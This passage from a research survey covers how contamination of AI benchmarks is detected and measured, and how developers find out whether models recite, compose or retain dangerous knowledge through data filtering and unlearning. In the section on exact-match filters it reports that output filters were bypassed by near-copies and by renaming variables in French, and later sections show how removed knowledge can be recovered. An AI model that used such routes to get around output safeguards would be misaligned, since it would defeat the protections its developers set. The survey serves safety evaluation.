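The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so ConStat uses a set of reference models to relate their scores. It finds where the tested model ranks among the reference models on the reference benchmark, then looks up the score that corresponds to that rank on the original. In an example from the paper, a model scores 60 percent on the reference benchmark. Models at that level usually score 37 percent on the original, which is harder, but this one scores 72 percent. The estimated inflation is 72 − 37 = 35 percentage points. ConStat repeats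 the calculation on random resamples of the questions and the reference models to test whether chance could explain the gap.

The choice of reference benchmark determines what a gap means.

| Reference benchmark | What an unexpectedly high original score suggests |
|---|---|
| The same questions, reworded | The model depends on the exact wording |
| New questions of the same kind | The model's advantage is limited to the published questions |
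| A different test of the same skill | The model's advantage is limited to this benchmark's style or format |

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on benchmark questions. With reworded questions, it detected 41 of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording (89.1 percent). With new questions, it detected 60 of the 61 models (98.4 percent), and the one it missed had gained only about 5 points. Its estimates of score inflation closely matched the actual gap between scores on the half of the questions used for training and the half left out.

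Among public models, ConStat estimated that Mistral 7B's score of 39 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was about 8 points too high. The largest estimate, 36 points for Microsoft's Phi-2 on the same benchmark, is probably misleading. The reference test was multiple-choice and required an immediate answer, while GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning. The researchers suspect that Phi-2, a small model with reasoning-focused training, was much better at problems where it could write out its reasoning.

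ConStat assumes that an uncontaminated model's scores on the two benchmarks would be related in the same way as the reference models' scores. If the reference models are contaminated too, ConStat measures only the inflation beyond theirs. A gap between the expected and actual scores also doesn't show that the model trained on the questions. If somebody makes a thousand versions of a model and publishes the one with the best score, that score will tend to be inflated even if none of the versions trained on the benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues count this as contamination, although it doesn't involve copying the questions or answers.

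### Audits with known answers

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran 335 audits on 25 models and knew enough about the models' training data to check the results. Only 201 audits (60 percent) were correct. The audits used dataset inference and two other methods, but not the order test or ConStat.

The table breaks down the total by method, using their detailed results. The last column shows how well an auditor would have done by always answering that the model had not trained on the data. An inconclusive result counts as wrong.

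| Method | Correct audits | Always answering "not trained on" |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | 96 of 144 (67%) |

Only dataset inference did better than this simple rule, and not by much. It was correct in 28 of 32 audits of Pythia models, for which Zarzecki and colleagues had properly matched held-out text. They then tested OLMo 2 models on benchmarks with separate training and test questions, using the test questions as the held-out set. Dataset inference flagged the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading benchmark, for all three models, although none had trained on them. The training and test questions probably differed in difficulty or style. Dataset inference also missed a medical benchmark that all seven medical models had trained on.

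Post-hoc dataset inference is for auditors who have no held-out text. They train a small language model on part of the suspect text, have it write new endings for the rest, and use those endings as the held-out set. With only 2,000 texts per set, the artificial endings were poor imitations. A classifier that saw only the text, and nothing from the audited model, could tell them from real endings with an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9. This difference hid any sign that the audited model had trained on the text, and 12 of 32 audits were correct. With endings from a generator trained on nearly all of the text, the classifier's AUC fell close to chance and 23 of the 32 audits were correct, but few benchmarks contain enough text to train such a generator.

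CoDeC measures whether adding another example from the same dataset to the prompt makes a text more probable. The added example usually raises the text's probability if the dataset is new to the model, and raises it less or even lowers it if the model has trained on the dataset. But a model trained on one half of a dataset also learns the style of the other half. In the Pythia audits, CoDeC flagged every training set and every test set, so it was right half the time. It may still be useful for comparing many models on one dataset.

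### How much contamination an audit can detect

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how to tell these apart in advance. Suppose the model trained on a fraction α of the benchmark's questions, and an auditor tests m of them. Whether any test can detect the contamination depends on the product

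α × ρ × √m

where ρ is separability, a measure of how differently the model behaves on questions it has trained on. For each possible behaviour, let r be its probability on a question the model trained on, divided by its probability on one it did not. Then ρ² is the average of (r − 1)² over the questions it did not train on. If r is always 1, ρ is zero and no number of questions will help. As the product approaches zero, a test's chance of flagging a contaminated benchmark falls to its false-positive rate.

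Auditors can't usually calculate ρ, but they can estimate the efficacy of a particular score from questions whose status they know:

efficacy = difference between the average scores of members and non-members / standard deviation among non-members

Efficacy is never greater than ρ. Averaging over m questions shrinks the random variation by a factor of √m, so contamination shifts the average score by α × efficacy × √m standard errors. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the result has to be 1.645 standard errors above the clean average to count. To exceed that 80 percent of the time, the expected shift has to be about 0.84 larger, or 2.486 in total. The smallest fraction that the audit can detect with 80 percent power is therefore about

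α = 2.486 / (efficacy × √m)

With an efficacy of 0.5 and 500 questions, this is 2.486 / (0.5 × 22.4), or about 22 percent. The next table gives the result for other values.

| Efficacy | 500 questions | 2,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Not detectable | 56% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 11% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 6% | 2.5% |

MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified each have 500 questions. If a model had trained on 50 of them and the efficacy was 0.5, the audit would detect the contamination only about 30 percent of the time. The formula also assumes the auditor knows the clean average exactly. Having to estimate it from 500 matched controls raises the smallest detectable fraction from 22 percent to about 31 percent.

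Shihab and colleagues found that the formula fails when it gives a small number of questions. They trained small models further on half of a text collection and kept the other half as controls, with nine valid combinations of model and text. They then used the formula to calculate how many texts to test for 80 percent power. The actual power was lower in all nine cases, ranging from 1 to 74 percent, and the formula typically gave about 60 percent of the number of texts the audit needed. In three earlier trials, it had given only 8 to 42 texts. The bell-curve approximation may be poor for such small samples, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

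They had more success with simulation. They drew repeated samples from texts whose status they knew, ran the real test on each sample, and increased the number of texts until the simulated power reached 80 percent. The recommended numbers of texts gave a power of 78.5 to 92 percent in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the simulation never reached 80 percent, so the procedure made no recommendation. The formula had recommended 22 texts for that case, which gave an actual power of 1 percent.

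How well the test works also depends on the form of the questions in the training data. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on 200 reading questions in different forms and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Exact copies left the strongest signal, followed by paraphrases and then versions with shuffled words. Training on the answers alone left no detectable signal. An audit with enough statistical power to detect exact copies may therefore miss paraphrases.

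All of this requires examples the model trained on and matched examples it didn't. Outside auditors of a closed model rarely have both, so they usually can't say how much contamination a negative result rules out.

### Further training can remove the signal

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, which can weaken the evidence of contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half of the questions in six benchmarks and used the other half as controls. Several membership inference methods could distinguish the two halves at first, but the signal weakened after ordinary reinforcement learning on unrelated problems. For a method based on the probability of the model's own answers, the average AUC fell from about 0.75 to 0.61, and it approached chance with longer training.

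The models kept part of the benefit. For one model, contamination initially added 8.8 percentage points to the average score, and after the further training it still scored 5.0 points higher than a clean model given the same training. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues contaminated models that had already learned to reason at length, and most detection methods were close to chance from the start. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen, so these controls no longer looked different from the contaminated questions.

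An AUC of 0.61 could be enough for a pooled test with well-matched controls, but an AUC near 0.5 provides almost no signal to pool. ConStat should be less vulnerable to this problem because it tests directly for an inflated score.

Another response is to make contamination harder. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the text of each question with intermediate values that a model calculates when reading it. A model can generate an answer from these values, but standard training requires the text. Different models calculate different values, so evaluators would have to translate them for each model. The protection would fail if somebody could reconstruct the questions.

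### The effect of exposure on scores

Of these tests, only ConStat estimates how many points a model gained from contamination. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this directly with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offers four possible values, and only one makes the program work. The correct value depends on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task, so a model without that fact can only guess and should be right 25 percent of the time.

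For each of two types of task, Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model. One copy learned the private facts for half of the tasks, and the other learned those for the other half. Every task therefore had one model exposed to its answer and a similar one that was not, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

| Model | Task type | Without exposure | With exposure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
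| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

The average gain was 6.3 points. It was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and averaged about 4 points when the tasks posed the same underlying problem with a differently structured database or program. Rewording a benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of having seen the answers.

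The gains are small given that the training data contained each private fact 64 times, in two formats. If a model either recalled the fact or guessed at random, a gain of 10.7 points means it recalled the fact about 14 percent of the time, and 3.2 points means about 4 percent.

These figures can't serve as a standard correction for contaminated scores, because they varied more than threefold between the four combinations and depend on settings such as how strongly the fine-tuning affects the model. The tasks were also designed so that ability doesn't help. On an ordinary benchmark, a model can already solve many of the questions, and seeing the answers to those adds nothing to its score. But worked solutions might teach it a method that also helps with other questions, which an arbitrary fact can't do.

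## Memorized dangerous content

When a chatbot gives a harmful technical answer, its developer needs to know where the answer came from to prevent another. The model may have recited the answer, reproducing the wording of a text in its training data, or composed it by combining facts and general skills into an answer that no single source contains. It may also have used ordinary knowledge, meaning a fact it learned in training but can state in its own words.

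Removing a document and all its copies from the next model's training data should prevent that model from reciting it, and an output filter may stop the current model from doing so. Neither helps much if the model can work out the same answer from ordinary textbooks. Whether the model recited or composed the answer also affects how much it helped the user, since a composed answer may be new, while a recited one was already available somewhere, though perhaps hard to find.

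Rewording the request is a simple first test, because recitation typically survives only small changes in wording, according to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026). If a model still answers a thoroughly reworded question, it is probably not just reciting. But the model may have learned the fact from a single dangerous document, so the test doesn't show that it composed the answer.

### Fixed items and exact-match filters

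Verbatim matching works best for items with only one correct form, such as leaked passwords, personal data and known harmful documents. A random twelve-character password made of letters and digits is one of about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, so a model that outputs a real one almost certainly got it from its training data or the prompt. A phone number alone is weaker evidence of copying, because many of the numbers a model might invent belong to somebody, but the right number next to the right name is much stronger evidence.

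Developers can remove many such items before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deleting duplicates and near-duplicates to reduce memorization, and removing sensitive personal information from all pretraining data.

Developers can also filter outputs, but *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed how easily a model can get around an exact-match filter. The filter blocked any token that would complete a run of tokens found in the training data, and the model picked another. The models then produced close copies with a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and".

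GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a filter that blocked matches of about 150 characters. Copilot did not complete a well-known public function, but when Ippolito and colleagues translated the variable names in the prompt into French, it wrote the same function with French names.

They also counted approximate copies, using a standard measure of word overlap with a cutoff of 0.75. In the worst case, this doubled the count of memorized passages. They warned that the cutoff could produce many false positives, and they had no matched controls for estimating how many. Cooper and colleagues, who used a control book, also found that exact matching misses a lot of memorized text.

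A filter that caught every near-copy would still not stop a model from explaining the same facts in new words. This matters for technical instructions, which are dangerous because of the facts they contain, but it hardly matters for a password, which is useless if altered.

### Controls for dangerous text

Matched controls for dangerous text are hard to find. A harmless biology article differs from a dangerous one in vocabulary, level of detail and intended readers, and any of these differences might make the dangerous article easier or harder for a model to predict. Keyword filtering makes matching even harder, because the dangerous documents left in the training data lack the filtered keywords and so differ systematically from those the model was not trained on.

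Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, compared material that is much further apart. They tested ten models on 96 questions about Harry Potter, which the models had learned about in training, and 100 about invented authors, whom they could not have learned about. The method compares a model's internal activity on a question that names its subject with its activity on the same question without the name. If the model has learned about the subject, the differences tend to point in the same direction across questions. All nine measures they tried separated the two sets of questions.

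This is good evidence that the measures respond to something related to knowledge. But Harry Potter also differs from the invented authors in being famous and belonging to one fictional world, so the false-positive rate could be higher for two obscure technical subjects. The measures also don't distinguish a recited answer from a composed one, since a model needs knowledge for both.

Similarity between two texts is also weaker evidence of copying when both are technically correct. For example, a first-aid manual and a chatbot may both recommend 30 chest compressions followed by 2 breaths. Any competent source would include this standard advice, so the likelihood ratio for copying is close to 1. The same is true of dangerous instructions to the extent that only one method works. Like shared mistakes, shared arbitrary details are stronger evidence, such as an unusual order for steps that could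 come in any order.

### Training with and without the material

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a model trained on the material with one trained without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering training data as effective against some unwanted capabilities, though it is costly for large datasets, makes errors and can reduce data quality.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open experiment of this kind. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They left the data unfiltered for one model. For another, they removed every document containing two or more of 6,178 terms common in papers on sensitive biology. This removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in a shorter final stage.

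The models were tested on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about material that is related to biological threats but is supposed to be harmless in itself. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 53% | 40% |
| 405 that other models answered from the options alone | 73% | 49% |
| The remaining 868 | 43% | 35% |
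| 1,076, with the model rating each option separately | 36% | 24% |

The last row is the most useful because the model is never shown the options side by side, so it can't compare them for clues. The filtered model scored no better than chance there, while its general knowledge scores hardly changed. It therefore couldn't work out the answers from the biology that remained, so the unfiltered model's advantage must have come from the removed documents as a whole.

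But the unfiltered model may have memorized sentences, learned facts that many papers repeat, or reasoned from those facts to an answer. Filtering out a whole subject removes the basis for all three, so this result doesn't show that the model recited anything. To isolate recitation, researchers would have to remove one document, leave the rest of the subject in place, and examine the wording of the answers.

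The filter also removed a lot of unrelated text. In tests on labelled documents, it caught 98 percent of the sensitive ones, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were sensitive. That share would probably be lower on the open web, where such documents are rarer. In another version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it classified as safe. The model trained on that version scored 35 percent on the 868 questions and 26 percent in the last test, so its low scores probably didn't depend on the loss of unrelated biology text.

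O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 new questions based on abstracts of scientific papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. They lacked the facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore compose a dangerous answer that it could not give alone.

### A harmless substitute

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses medicine as a substitute for dangerous subjects, because small models know too little about those subjects for researchers to measure the effect of filtering. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge but keep related knowledge, such as biology. One filter removed whole documents, and another hid only the medical tokens within them.

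Rathi and Radford measured the effect in training computation. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest model trained with hidden medical tokens, using about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Document filtering probably had less effect partly because many medical sentences occur in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English web pages.

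The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They could still produce medical vocabulary but usually combined it incorrectly, and one answer called bone cysts a type of bacteria. A model can therefore write fluent prose on a subject without the knowledge to answer correctly. These were small models, and a larger one might infer more from the biology it kept.

### How quickly a model relearns

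Researchers often check whether a model lacks knowledge of a subject by fine-tuning it on that subject and watching how fast the knowledge returns. If the knowledge is only hidden, a little training should bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found much faster recovery. They removed the fifth of their training data with the most medical content and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about as much text as one novel, the model predicted such papers as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

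A novel's worth of papers can't replace the medical facts in a fifth of the training data. The model probably relearned mainly the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which is enough to improve its predictions of most tokens. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, which depend more on particular facts. The two results are therefore compatible, although the models also differed in size and subject.

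Glarou and Jaggi also tried actively suppressing medical knowledge. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make some of the removed documents less probable. This raised the amount of text needed for recovery to 2.09 million tokens. The filtered model had not trained on those documents either, so the increase can't mean that the suppressed model knew fewer medical facts. Developers can therefore make a subject harder for a model to learn without reducing what it already knows, which is useful for safety.

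Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed this directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They multiplied one group of parameters by a constant and divided another group by the same constant. The changes cancel out, so the model's outputs stay exactly the same, but it responds differently to fine-tuning. They then trained the models for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio.

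| Model | Correct on training questions | Correct on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With the right rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. With a different rescaling, the unfiltered model, despite having trained on all the sensitive papers, did worse than the filtered one on other questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the researchers happened to represent the model.

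Their evidence against using relearning speed to measure missing knowledge is convincing. It doesn't affect the scores before fine-tuning, because rescaling leaves the outputs unchanged. The filtered model also remained 6 points behind on questions outside its training set, even at its faster setting. That gap could be due to chance, since each model had only three runs and the results varied considerably, or to facts the filtered model still lacked.

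### Facts that no document states

Removing every statement of a fact from the training data may not stop a model from learning it if other documents imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with harmless facts. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement identified the city, but the model could often say it was Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

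The model can't have recited this, because the researchers invented the name "City 50337" for the experiment and nothing in the training data connected it with Paris. To rule out lucky guesses, they compared how often the model gave the right answer with how often it gave the same answer about other hidden cities.

This kind of inference was unreliable. In another task, the model failed to work out some mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 where the researchers compared the two, so current models may be better still. But the city task was unusually easy in one respect, because the model had thousands of measurements pointing to a city it already knew well. Hints about a dangerous fact are likely to be fewer and less consistent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question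 whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passed a filter.

An answer can also combine recitation and composition. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a model that memorized 100 statements of the form "A is the mother of B". After fine-tuning on a harmful statement about 50 of those pairs, the model applied it to the rest. It had memorized which names belong together, but no training text contained the harmful claim about the other 50 pairs. Deleting the original 100 statements would probably have prevented this, although none of them was harmful.

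### Losing the text and losing the knowledge

Unlearning methods try to remove something from a trained model, usually by training it further. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) distinguishes between removing a whole subject, which researchers test with WMDP, and removing particular items, which they test with TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors. The two need different measurements. *GROM* (2026) uses text overlap and extraction to score unlearning on TOFU, but on WMDP it measures only the drop in correct answers, which it describes as suppressing a capability, not removing memorization.

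A model can lose the exact wording of a text but keep the facts. Suppose it was trained on a sentence saying that an invented author was born in Lisbon and kept bees. After unlearning, it might no longer reproduce that sentence but still answer "Lisbon" when asked where the beekeeping novelist came from. *SAUL* (2026) therefore also tests its unlearning method with reworded questions. If the model fails those too, it has lost more than the wording, but another kind of prompt might still elicit the fact.

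Peleg and colleagues tested how well low overlap predicts real removal. They used five unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare from three models. They counted a removal as successful if the overlap between the model's answers and the original ones fell below 0.10 and its answers on other material remained mostly intact. They then tried to recover the knowledge in four ways, including putting related examples in the prompt.

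Some methods for removing knowledge from a model work mainly on its outputs, while one scrambles its internal representations of the subject. These methods could produce the same text overlap even when the models' internal activity was clearly different. The internal measures also predicted how easily examples in the prompt would recover the knowledge, but the correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.5. For other ways of recovering it, different measures worked best, and the direction of the relationship varied. The internal measures are useful for comparing methods across many models, but they can't show whether a particular model has lost a particular fact.

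Peleg and colleagues consider a model that never trained on the subject the ideal comparison, but they think training one is too expensive. However, O'Brien and colleagues have published models trained on data filtered to exclude sensitive biology. Researchers could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and check how closely its answers and internal activity then resemble those of the filtered one.

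### Whether hazard tests overstate ability

A high score on a test like WMDP-Bio may not reflect dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options without the questions. The models were right 50 to 55 percent of the time, and all three chose the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. Always picking the longest option would be right 46 percent of the time.

Contamination is not needed to explain this. Llama 3.3, which had the highest score of the three models, had a reported training data cutoff of December 2023, three months before WMDP's release. Some of the 405 questions are still useful, because sometimes only one option is a true statement and a model that knows biology can recognize it. Many of the questions probably measure knowledge as well as test-taking skill, since filtering reduced accuracy on them from 73 to 49 percent.

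WMDP's questions have another link to training data, because its makers drew them from published scientific papers. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) use the term "derivative contamination" for cases where a test's source material is in the training data but the test itself isn't. Neither keeping the questions secret nor searching the training data for their wording prevents this.

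Whether this makes a score misleading depends on what the developer uses it to measure. If the developer wants to find out which sensitive facts a model can recall, the test should detect facts learned from the original papers. But recalled facts make the model look more capable than it is if the developer uses the score to judge how well it would solve new problems in biology. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination. Their coders examined 41 model releases and evaluation papers and found none that addressed all five.

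None of these studies measures how many points a model gains on WMDP from having seen the questions themselves. A contamination audit could estimate this if the makers of a hazard test withheld a random part of it.

Public questions can also make a model look safer than it is. *SAUL*, for instance, compares unlearning methods after tuning each one until the model scores close to 25 percent on WMDP. This is a fair way to compare how much general ability each method preserves. But because researchers chose the settings to produce that score, the score is weak evidence that the model would do equally badly on new questions about the same subjects.

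### The missing error rates

No published study appears to report how often any method mistakes recited dangerous content for composed content, or the reverse. The available error rates measure other things. For example, the keyword filter's 98 percent figure is how often it recognized sensitive documents, whether or not a model had memorized them.

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) comes closer to separating copying from independent generation through its choice of prompts. A quarter of its 200 new prompts ask for existing knowledge, and another quarter ask for something novel. But these categories describe the requests, not the answers, and a model may answer a request for something novel by reciting an obscure paper, or work out the answer to a factual question from general principles.

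Researchers could measure the error rates with harmless material. They could write technical documents about an invented machine, split them at random between two models, as Singh did with private facts, and ask both models the same questions. The model that had not seen the relevant document could still answer some questions correctly from general engineering knowledge. If a detector flagged those answers as recited, they would be false positives. The rates might differ for dangerous material, because developers have already filtered much of it out and models often refuse to discuss the rest.
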